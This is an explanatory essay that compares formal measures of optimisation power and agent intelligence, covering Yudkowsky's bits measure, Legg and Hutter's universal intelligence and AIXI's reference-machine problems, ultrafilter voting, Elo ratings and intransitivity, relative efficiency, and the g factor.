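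You need to know an agent's preferences before you can rank the outcomes. Otherwise you could flip a coin 30 times, claim that some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes attributing a goal to something only if doing so lets you describe future events more briefly. This rules out the mind in the coin example, because its supposed wish doesn't help you predict the next flip. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found between a skilled agent and an inept one with the opposite goal.

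The score also depends on how finely you divide the world into outcomes. If you split each of the 995 worse outcomes into ten more detailed ones, the agent's result is now among the best 5 of 9,955, and its score rises from 7.6 bits to 11, even though the agent has done nothing new.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) avoids this problem with a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. The share in the formula becomes the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Splitting an outcome no longer changes the score, because the parts divide its probability between them. If the best 5 outcomes had a 25% chance of happening anyway, the agent exerted only 2 bits of optimisation.

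But somebody has to supply the default distribution. To score the friend who drives you to the airport, you might compare him with a driver who turns at random. You can't get this default from your actual beliefs, because you expect your friend to reach the airport whichever way he turns. A comment below *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, quotes an essay that raises this objection. To construct the default, you have to forget that your friend is trying to reach the airport while remembering everything else about the city, so you must already know which part of the world is the agent.

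Even with an agreed default, the score measures how unlikely a result is to occur by chance, not how hard it is to produce on purpose. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, although anyone could press either.

A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes a similar point with two puzzles. The first is to find $y$ such that $x + y = z$, given $x$ and $z$. The second is to set each variable in a long logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. If each puzzle has only one right answer, 1,000 binary digits long, solving either takes 1,000 bits of optimisation power. But any computer can subtract quickly, whereas nobody knows a fast method that works for all logic puzzles of this kind.

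### Taking account of how much better an outcome is

Optimisation power uses only the order of an agent's preferences. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is thousands of bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replies that this is due to the problem rather than a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

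That reply is reasonable for a result that has already happened, but the order of preferences isn't enough to judge a plan whose result is uncertain. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent and equally likely by default. A safe plan guarantees the outcome worth 3, while a gamble gives an even chance of 0 or 4. A plan's score is the average optimisation power of its possible results. The default chance of an outcome worth at least 3 is two thirds, so the safe plan scores $-\log_2(2/3) = 0.58$ bits. The gamble has an even chance of 0 bits or 1.58 bits, so it scores 0.79. The gamble scores higher even though its expected utility is 2, which is lower than the 2.33 from doing nothing.

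*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a repair that takes the share of default *expected utility*, rather than default *probability*, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the agent's. Utilities have no natural zero, so you measure each one from the utility of the worst outcome.

This repair fails in the case that motivated it. The post wants an agent that achieves the second-best of three outcomes to earn more credit when that outcome is nearly as good as the best. But the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the other two always account for all of it, and the second-best outcome always scores $-\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. In the example above, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. If you add an impossible catastrophe with a utility of −1,000, it scores 1.58. (Both posts claim that a bad enough catastrophe would push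 the score towards zero. By the formula in the sequel, it actually pushes the score back to Yudkowsky's original figure and so cancels the repair.)

Another proposal, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities so that maximising expected utility becomes the same as minimising a number of bits. But doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits between any two actions, even though the agent's preferences stay the same.

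*Optimisation Measures* then lists six conditions that a good measure should meet. It should vary smoothly and stay the same if you multiply all utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them. It should be zero when the agent leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for plans with higher expected utility. If you choose between two plans by tossing a coin, the score should be the average of their scores. The post proves that any measure meeting all six conditions is just expected utility on some scale, so such a measure adds nothing new.

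Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, suggested a measure that gives up the last condition. It asks how much an agent would have to disturb the default distribution to achieve at least as much expected utility as its plan does. The standard formula for the distance from a distribution $p$ to another distribution $p'$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, and Garrabrant takes its smallest value:

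$$OP_G = \min_{p'} \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)},$$

where $p$ is the default and $p'$ ranges over all distributions with at least the plan's expected utility. For the safe plan, the nearest such distribution gives the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. For a plan that makes things worse, the score is minus the smallest disturbance that would undo the damage.

| | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
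|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Doing nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Gamble | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure ranks the plans correctly, but you can no longer score each outcome separately and average the scores. It still needs a default distribution.

You could instead compare the agent's plan with other plans. Yudkowsky suggested this in *Optimization* (2008), for agents whose utilities you know. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, has a version that counts policies. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random, the score is

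$$-\log_2 P\big(EU(\pi') \ge EU(\pi)\big).$$

This measure solves the two-button problem. If half of all policies press the better button, pressing it earns 1 bit, however good the result. A lottery winner earns no credit for luck, since every ticket had the same expected utility. The safe plan also ranks above the gamble. But you now have to choose how to draw policies at random. If a random policy just guesses an answer, solving the subtraction puzzle still earns the same score as solving the logic puzzle.

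The score also depends on whose probabilities you use to calculate expected utility. Yudkowsky points out that if the agent knows more than you do, you will underestimate the agent. You would notice only if the agent kept doing better than you expected.

### Paying for results

A reader of *Optimization* objected that if time and memory don't count, the best method is usually to try every possibility. One reply, in the comments below *How to measure optimisation power*, is that an exhaustive search scores nothing if it runs out of time before finding an answer. On this view, the score measures a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, rather than a method. This is sensible, but the score then doesn't show whether a system did well because of a clever program or a fast computer.

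Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation power divided by the resources used. He therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards, because it needs far more time and material than engineers do, even though it produced the butterfly and people can't yet build one.

Dividing by resources can make a program look less intelligent just because it ran for longer. Consider a program that tries solutions at random and keeps the best. After 1,000 tries, its best solution will typically be in the top thousandth, which is about 10 bits. After a million tries it reaches about 20 bits, but its score per try has fallen from 0.01 bits to 0.00002, a factor of 500. A comment below *Economic Definition of Intelligence* also argues that saving resources matters only because you could use them for something else you want, so it makes no sense to ask how economically an agent pursues everything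 it wants.

Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

### Rewards in every computable environment

Optimisation power measures an agent's success at one goal. Legg and Hutter want to measure success in general, following the informal definition of intelligence that MIRI adopted. In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward at each step, and the agent responds with an action. The rewards define the goal, so a chess environment might give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

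Let $V^\pi_\mu$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total never exceeds 1. The *universal intelligence* of the policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu.$$

The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(\mu)$ of an environment $\mu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

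The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum has to stay finite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but an agent that expected 58 would usually do badly.

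Different weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B earns 0.5 and 0.8. If the first environment's program is one bit shorter, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, and we can scale them to 2/3 and 1/3:

$$\text{A: } \tfrac{2}{3}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) = 0.67, \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac{2}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.8) = 0.60.$$

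If the second environment's program is one bit shorter instead, A's score drops to 0.43 and B's rises to 0.70. Even with the original weights, B could point out how A should have acted in the second environment, so A's higher score doesn't make it efficient relative to B.

Legg and Hutter check that the score ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. It would score higher still if it remembered more of its history and looked further ahead. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score.

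*AIXI*, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It gives each environment an initial probability based on $2^{-K(\mu)}$, updates these probabilities as it receives observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It scores highest because the measure uses the same weights. No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, so no computer could run AIXI and nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score with a large sample of random environments.

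### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program written in its own language. Any such machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so changing machines changes $K$ by at most the length of the translator. Even with a 20-bit translator, though, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million.

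Legg and Hutter warned that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the effect can be large. For any chosen environment, such as chess, one can design a machine that simulates chess when it receives the one-bit program "1" and simulates other environments only when the program begins with eleven zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2 and all the other environments together have less than 1/1,000, so Deep Blue would score close to the maximum.

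Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI itself can behave absurdly with a badly chosen universal Turing machine. For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing the left button, they construct a machine that puts a large weight on a "hell" environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent presses left but never gives any reward again once it presses anything else.

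Suppose AIXI starts 99% sure that it is in the hell environment. While it keeps pressing left, the hell environment and the normal ones produce the same observations, so it stays 99% sure. Pressing right can't be worth more than about 0.01, because even the highest possible reward has only a 1% chance of being available. AIXI will therefore keep pressing left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. In a task that rewards guessing binary digits correctly, it could make AIXI follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

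The same construction distorts the scores. If you build AIXI with one machine's weights but measure it by another's, its score can be as close as you like to the lowest possible. You can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a measure that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards every other first action forever. AIXI then scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. Scores can also be made misleadingly high, because for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine's weights give almost the highest possible score.

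One machine can give every policy the same score if agents care about only a fixed number of steps. Each of its environment programs begins with a string of bits that determines, at each step, whether to swap the agent's two actions. All the strings have equal weight, so both actions are equally good on average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another bad choice of weights, which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

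Perhaps nobody would choose such perverse machines, but they show that the definition needs a restriction on the reference machine, even if ordinary programming languages don't all rank agents absurdly. It is hard to say what that restriction should be. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard, and it might not exclude the dogmatic machines either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the translator in one direction need be only 7 bits long when the threshold is 0.01. The length of the other translator depends mainly on how hard it is to describe the standard machine and the favoured policy, and a policy such as "always press left" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines from how easily machines imitate one another, but failed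 because the average he was looking for doesn't exist.

A more successful reply concerns AIXI rather than the score. AIXI keeps its mistaken initial beliefs because it explores too little to correct them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of learning among several agents, accepts that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and suggests better exploration as a remedy. One method is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random, with probabilities set by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. An agent with a dogmatic prior would then occasionally press right and observe the result.

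Exploration can reduce an agent's dependence on its initial weights, but the intelligence score still uses weights and needs a reference machine. Exploration can also be ruinous if some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can meet one standard of eventual optimality by entering a trap, because it may then easily do as well as any agent could from there.

### Equal weights, or no weights

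If no set of weights is clearly right, one might weight all environments equally. This requires a finite number of environments, so Hibbard considers simulations with a limited number of internal states. He assumes that no simulation ever returns to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to simulations of the same size. He proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

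Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, left or right, at each of two steps, and each press pays 0 or 1. Rewards can be assigned to the four possible presses in $2^4 = 16$ ways, each of which is a different environment. An agent that earned 1 by pressing left the first time might sensibly press left again. But for every environment in which that second press pays 1, there is another that is identical except that it pays 0. Across all 16 environments, the agent therefore averages 0.5 per press, the same as an agent that presses at random or always switches buttons. This is a version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result about search methods that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

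Learning helps only if the past is a guide to the future, and weighting all environments equally removes that connection. A useful measure therefore has to give some environments more weight than others. Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, with upper and lower limits on program length. Small changes in an agent's actions would then usually have small effects, as they do in the physical world, and no single environment could dominate the score. He admits that the weights reflect intuitions people form by living in that world. His scores would therefore be informative about agents in environments like ours, but they would not be the neutral measure Legg and Hutter wanted.

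Hibbard also questions whether simple environments should count most. He argues that shorter programs are better as explanations, but here the programs are test questions, and longer programs are harder questions. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that a very complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. But their weights still give little credit for solving a problem that is both complex and hard.

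The remaining option is to use no weights and look for policies that no other policy dominates, which economists call *Pareto optimal*. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal in this class therefore doesn't favour AIXI over any other policy.

No policy dominates a rival, because you can always build an environment where the rival does better. For example, a clever policy that differs from one that always presses left must at some point press right after a history that both policies could have produced. An environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left, or 0 forever if it presses right. The clever policy does worse there. The same construction works for any policy and any rival. Restricting the comparison to simpler environments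 may not help, because this one needs only a finite amount of memory.

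## Can two agents be ranked by comparing them directly?

Dominance doesn't require weighting the environments, but if the comparison includes every computable environment, dominance can't rank any two policies that ever act differently. Where they first differ, one environment can reward the first policy's action and another can reward the second's.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a pair of environments of this kind. In one, the first button leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the second leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The other environment swaps the buttons. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to press one of the buttons, and either choice leads to hell in one of the two environments.

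Restricting the comparison to an ordinary domain doesn't always help. In tic-tac-toe, the environments are the possible opponents. One opponent might blunder if you open on the edge of the board but otherwise play perfectly. A careful player who always opens in the centre draws with this opponent, while a careless player who opens on the edge might win, so the careful player doesn't dominate the careless one. The careful player does dominate if all the opponents play perfectly, because then nobody can do better than a draw and only the careless player ever loses.

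### Hutter's order relation

Hutter proposed a weaker requirement than dominance. He compares two policies by the reward you should expect from each, averaged over all environments, and requires one to be at least as good after every possible history:

$$p \succeq p' \quad\text{if}\quad V^{p}_{\xi}(h) \ge V^{p'}_{\xi}(h)\ \text{ for every history } h.$$

Here $V^{p}_{\xi}(h)$ is the expected future reward if policy $p$ takes over after history $h$. The average $\xi$ is over every environment consistent with $h$, with more weight on those with shorter programs, as in Legg and Hutter's later score.

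The score ranks any two policies because it compares them only from the start, but the order relation often leaves two policies unranked. Suppose one chess program plays better from level positions and another from bad ones. The order relation doesn't rank either above the other, though the first may well have the higher score because it seldom gets into bad positions.

AIXI ranks first in this order because, after every history, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under the same average. Hutter believed that the order correctly captures the intuitive meaning of intelligence, and noted that if this were proved, AIXI would be universally optimal. But AIXI would rank first whatever weights the average used. Leike and Hutter later constructed dogmatic priors, and an AIXI that never stopped pressing left because of such a prior would still rank first in the order built from it.

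Hutter asked how useful the relation would be for ranking policies of intermediate intelligence. For agents with limited resources, he defined a second order and an agent, AIXI*tl*, that ranks above every agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and runs for at most $t$ steps. AIXI*tl* itself needs roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, which even for 100-bit programs is about $10^{30}$ times the step limit of the agents it outranks.

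### An election among environments

Both of Hutter's approaches weight environments by the length of their programs. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) drops the weights and treats the comparison of two agents as an election, in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

One voter isn't enough. Alexander proves that for any agent and any single environment, some other agent earns exactly the same reward while ignoring everything it observes. If a robot finds its way through a maze, you can record its movements and build a second robot that repeats them blindly. In that maze the two are equally good. (Alexander assumes that neither agents nor environments involve chance, so the recording always works.)

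Majority voting among several environments can go round in circles. Suppose three environments rank agents A, B and C as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | A | B | C |
| Environment 2 | B | C | A |
| Environment 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. *Arrow's impossibility theorem* shows that other voting rules have problems too. It applies to rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking. The theorem has two conditions. The group ranking must follow any unanimous preference, and its order of two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two. With finitely many voters, the only rules that satisfy both conditions are dictatorships, in which one voter always decides. For Alexander, a dictator would be a single environment, which he has already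 ruled out.

Researchers hold such elections with finitely many voters. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes one with 57 votes, each a ranking of the competing programs by their average scores on a different Atari video game. Any rule for combining the votes must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions.

With infinitely many voters, the theorem allows other rules. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that each acceptable rule corresponds to an *ultrafilter*, which you can think of as a list of winning blocs of voters. An ultrafilter has to meet four conditions:

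- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc.
- The voters that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any set of voters, either that set or everyone outside it is a winning bloc.

An ultrafilter is *free* if no single voter is a winning bloc, meaning there is no dictator. Alexander counts A as more intelligent than B if the environments where A earns more than B form a winning bloc.

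This order ranks every pair of agents. The environments divide into those where A does better, those where B does better and those where they tie, and exactly one of these three sets is a winning bloc. If two of them were, their overlap would be a winning bloc too, but it is empty, and the empty set can't be one. If none of them were, their three complements would all be winning blocs, but those also have no member in common. The order is also transitive, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. This is because the environments where A beats B and those where B beats C are both winning blocs, so their overlap is one too, and A beats C everywhere in that overlap.

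Free ultrafilters provably exist, but nobody can give an explicit example of one. In every free ultrafilter, any set that leaves out only finitely many environments is a winning bloc, so an agent that does better in all but finitely many environments ranks higher. But this never happens if the voters include every computable environment, because you can vary the two-environment construction endlessly, for example by changing what the agents observe afterwards. Each agent therefore does better in infinitely many environments. Any infinite set of environments is a winning bloc in some free ultrafilter, so for any two agents A and B that ever act differently, some of these orders put A first and others put B first.

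Alexander accepts that the ranking depends on the electorate and considers this an advantage, since different electorates might measure different kinds of intelligence. To compare specialists, he restricts the electorate, for instance by making each voter a game of chess against a particular program. But nobody can write down a free ultrafilter, so we can't tell which kind of intelligence one measures or use one to compare two real programs.

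The order can also rank two agents equal when one is much better than the other. Suppose half the environments reward building hives, half reward building dams, and the first observation reveals which. An agent that builds hives exactly as a bee does and dams exactly as a beaver does dominates both animals within these environments. But either the hive environments or the dam environments form a winning bloc. If the hive environments do, the combined agent ties with the bee, despite being far better at building dams. If the dam environments do, it ties with the beaver. Alexander proves a general version of this result for agents combined in this way.

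The size of a lead within an environment also doesn't matter. Earning 10,000 more than a rival counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by arguing that for every environment there is another that differs only in having all its rewards multiplied by 10,000, so the size of a reward is arbitrary. This is a fair point about comparing rewards between environments, but it doesn't explain why an agent that wins narrowly in many environments should rank above one that wins by a wide margin in the rest.

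### Ranking agents by what they know

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) takes a second approach, ranking agents by the largest infinite numbers they can describe. These numbers are *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and so on. A program that prints all of these stands for $\omega$, the first infinite ordinal, which is followed by $\omega + 1$. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those it knows a program for, given unlimited time to think.

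Alexander proves that if one agent knows another's code and knows that everything the other believes is true, the first has the higher level. The first agent can write a program that prints every ordinal program the second knows. It also knows that this new program stands for a larger ordinal than any of the printed programs do.

Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a machine's designer would presumably know its code and know that its mathematical beliefs were true, and so would rank above it. He allows that two designers might avoid this by each keeping part of the code secret from the other. A more basic problem is that the ranking ignores speed. An idealised mathematician who knew a theorem-proving program's code, and knew that it never proved anything false, would rank above it even if the program took a second to find proofs that would take her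 a century. Alexander compares his measure to an IQ score and accepts that agents probably can't all be put in a single order of real intelligence.

### Elo ratings

When agents can play against each other, you can compare them without choosing a set of environments. The usual method is the rating system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. Each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the system predicts that

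$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. In a common version of the system, a player rated 1600 gains 8 points for beating one rated 1400 and loses 24 if she is beaten.

Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating can be interpreted only within the group of players it was calculated from. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models play chess by typing their moves, with 40 games between each pair. They set the weakest model's rating to 0, which put the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 1325. To relate these ratings to an outside scale, they also had to run games between the models and the chess program Stockfish at several skill levels.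 A model that proposed four illegal moves in a row lost the game, so the ratings measure both strategy and the ability to keep track of the board.

Elo's formula assumes that skill is transitive. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, each agent wins half its games and all three ratings end up equal. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning for both agents in every game, when the actual chances are 70% and 30%.

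The ratings can be even more misleading if some pairs play more often than others. Suppose A and C never meet. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so A's rating settles 147 points above B's, and B's settles 147 above C's. Elo then gives A an 84% chance against C, though C would win 70% of their games. If A and B are the pair that never meets, B comes top and A comes last. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that each schedule leads to a unique set of final ratings, as long as the games connect all the players, and that at least two schedules lead to different ratings whenever no set of ratings fits all the true chances of winning.

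Adding copies of a player has a similar effect. If ten copies of B join the pool and everyone plays everyone equally often, A's rating ends up about 224 points above C's because A usually beats the copies, even though neither A nor C has changed. Elo then predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time.

### Cycles in real games

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found a real cycle among three Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a *value network*, which judges positions, and the other a *policy network*, which suggests moves. The third was Zen, an older program.

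| | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from *multidimensional Elo* (mElo), which Balduzzi and colleagues designed to handle cycles. Each player $i$ gets a rating and two further numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the system adds $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$ to the rating difference (after rescaling) before it calculates $i$'s chance of beating $j$. If you plot A, B and C at equal distances around a circle, using $u$ and $v$ as coordinates, this term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. The predictions improve, but the players no longer have a single order of strength.

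The same paper proposes *Nash averaging*, which still gives each player a single rating but removes the effect of copies. It uses a game in which two people each choose a player to represent them and try to win the match. In the 70% cycle, their best strategy is to choose A, B or C at random with equal probability. Nash averaging rates each player by how well it does against this mixture, so all three tie. If ten copies of B join, they share B's third of the probability, and the ratings stay the same.

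Balduzzi and colleagues also apply Nash averaging to tasks, treating each task as an opponent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the ratings may depend on just a few tasks, and that a method which ignores copies of a task gives you no way to make an important task count for more. For example, if you care ten times as much about dams as about hives, adding nine copies of the dam task won't give dams more weight.

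Even without a cycle, Elo can rank a player below someone they usually beat. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, A wins 55% of games and B wins 70%. Elo therefore rates B higher and wrongly predicts that B will usually beat A. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) use examples of this kind in *On the Limitations of Elo* to argue that Elo fails even in transitive games. This is a failure if a rating is supposed to predict who would win a match. But many tournaments would give B first prize, so "better player" could mean either the one who usually wins head-to-head or the one who wins more games overall.

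How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model behind Elo on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and people's votes between language models. All eight departed from the model by more than chance would explain, yet Elo and its close variants predicted results better than more flexible systems in six of them. Flexible systems have more numbers to estimate, which is difficult when most pairs of players never meet. They did better when there were 27 competitors with thousands of games each, as in the card game Hearthstone.

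These tests reject Elo's formula, not transitivity, since a game can be transitive without fitting the formula. Cycles are harder to establish because they also arise by chance. If three equally strong players each play a series against the other two, and no series is drawn, there are eight equally likely patterns of winners. Two of them are cycles, so skill would appear intransitive in a quarter of such contests.

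### Does efficiency put agents in order?

You can also use efficiency to compare two agents directly by treating one as the observer of the other. This ordering would count agent A as at least as capable as agent B if A is efficient relative to B.

This relation leaves many pairs of agents unranked. In the parcel example, you could predict that the agent's estimate of 20 kg was too low, and the agent could predict that your estimate of 25 kg was too high, so each of you was inefficient relative to the other. The same can happen with choices: a chess player who specialises in openings and another who specialises in endgames can each find improvements in the other's play.

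If two agents are efficient relative to each other, they must give the same estimate, provided that they started with the same probabilities (a *common prior*) and can see each other's estimates. Let $a$ and $b$ be their estimates of $X$. If the first agent is efficient relative to the second, then $E[X \mid a, I_2] = a$, where $I_2$ is everything the second agent knows. That includes $b$. Averaging over the rest of $I_2$ gives

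$$E[X \mid a, b] = a.$$

The same argument with the agents swapped gives $E[X \mid a, b] = b$, so $a = b$. If two such agents still disagree after seeing each other's estimates, at least one of them could improve on the other, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

Two agents can agree without having used everything they know between them. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and each agent sees only one of them. Both agents give a 50% chance that the coins match. Neither can improve on the other's answer, so they are efficient relative to each other, but they would know the answer if they shared what they saw. An agent can therefore be efficient relative to every individual person without being efficient relative to people who share what they know. So Yudkowsky's standard, which compares the agent with humanity as a whole, is stricter than comparing it with each person separately.

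More surprisingly, efficiency isn't transitive. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster uses a radar to give either an 80% or a 20% chance of rain. On half of all days the radar works, and she gives 80% whenever it will rain and 20% whenever it won't. On the other days the radar is faulty, and she chooses the right one of these two forecasts only 60% of the time. She can't tell whether the radar is working, so she gives the same two forecasts on all days, and it rains on 80% of the days when she forecasts 80%. An almanac gives a 50% chance every day. A technician knows whether the radar is working, but all he knows about the weather is how often it rains.

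The forecaster is efficient relative to the almanac, which has nothing to add to her forecasts. The almanac is efficient relative to the technician, because the state of the radar doesn't tell him whether it will rain. But the forecaster isn't efficient relative to the technician. When she says 80% and he knows that the radar is working, he can be certain of rain. (Blackwell's order avoids this problem, because a garbled copy of a garbled copy is still a garbled copy.)

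Efficiency forms a proper order among agents with a common prior when each one knows everything the agents below it know and makes full use of it. The radar example doesn't meet this condition because the technician knows something the forecaster doesn't.

Mutual efficiency doesn't require two agents to make the same choice. Agents with the same goal and a common prior might choose different moves, as long as both expect the moves to be equally good once they have seen each other's choice. If their goals differ, they needn't rate the moves as equally good. A paperclip maximiser and a stamp collector could each be unable to find a better plan for the other's goal, but this doesn't determine which of them would win if they competed for the same factory.

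## How do these criteria differ from ordinary ideas of intelligence?

A sheet of paper that lists a perfect reply to every position in tic-tac-toe is efficient at that game relative to all of humanity, because nobody can find a better move than the one it lists. Yet hardly anyone would call the sheet intelligent. People often use "more capable" and "more intelligent" interchangeably, but Yudkowsky never offered efficiency as a theory of intelligence. Psychologists and AI researchers have several ideas of intelligence that would rank the sheet, and some people, differently than efficiency does.

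### General mental ability

In the early 20th century, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first intelligence test to distinguish children with mental disabilities from those with behaviour problems. Around the same time, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed that a single factor of general intelligence, the *g factor*, influenced all the results.

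Psychologists estimate g by *factor analysis*. In the simplest version, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$z_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i,$$

where $g$ is the person's level on the common factor, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_i$ covers everything specific to that test. If $z_i$ and $g$ are on a standard scale and the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with puzzles. Values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for $\lambda$ reproduce all three correlations. With three tests you can nearly always find values that fit, so this example proves little. With six tests, six values have to account for fifteen correlations, and a good fit means more.

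g describes how people differ from one another, so you couldn't find it by examining one person. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) compares it to physical fitness. If many people ran, swam and did sit-ups, their results would probably correlate, and you could calculate a general factor of fitness. But the fittest person on Earth would be helpless on Venus. Intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, so g is general only across those tasks.

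A person with high g will often be hard to improve on, so g and efficiency partly agree. But g compares her results with other people's, whereas efficiency depends on whether other people could correct her. She could be in the top 1% on g and still make an error that a ten-year-old can foresee.

### Achieving goals in a wide range of environments

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems". Legg and Hutter found that the definitions commonly describe intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with its environment, connect it with success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts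 to different goals and environments. They combined these features by defining intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they based their universal intelligence score on this definition. They didn't list learning or understanding separately, because an agent needs both to succeed in such a wide range of environments.

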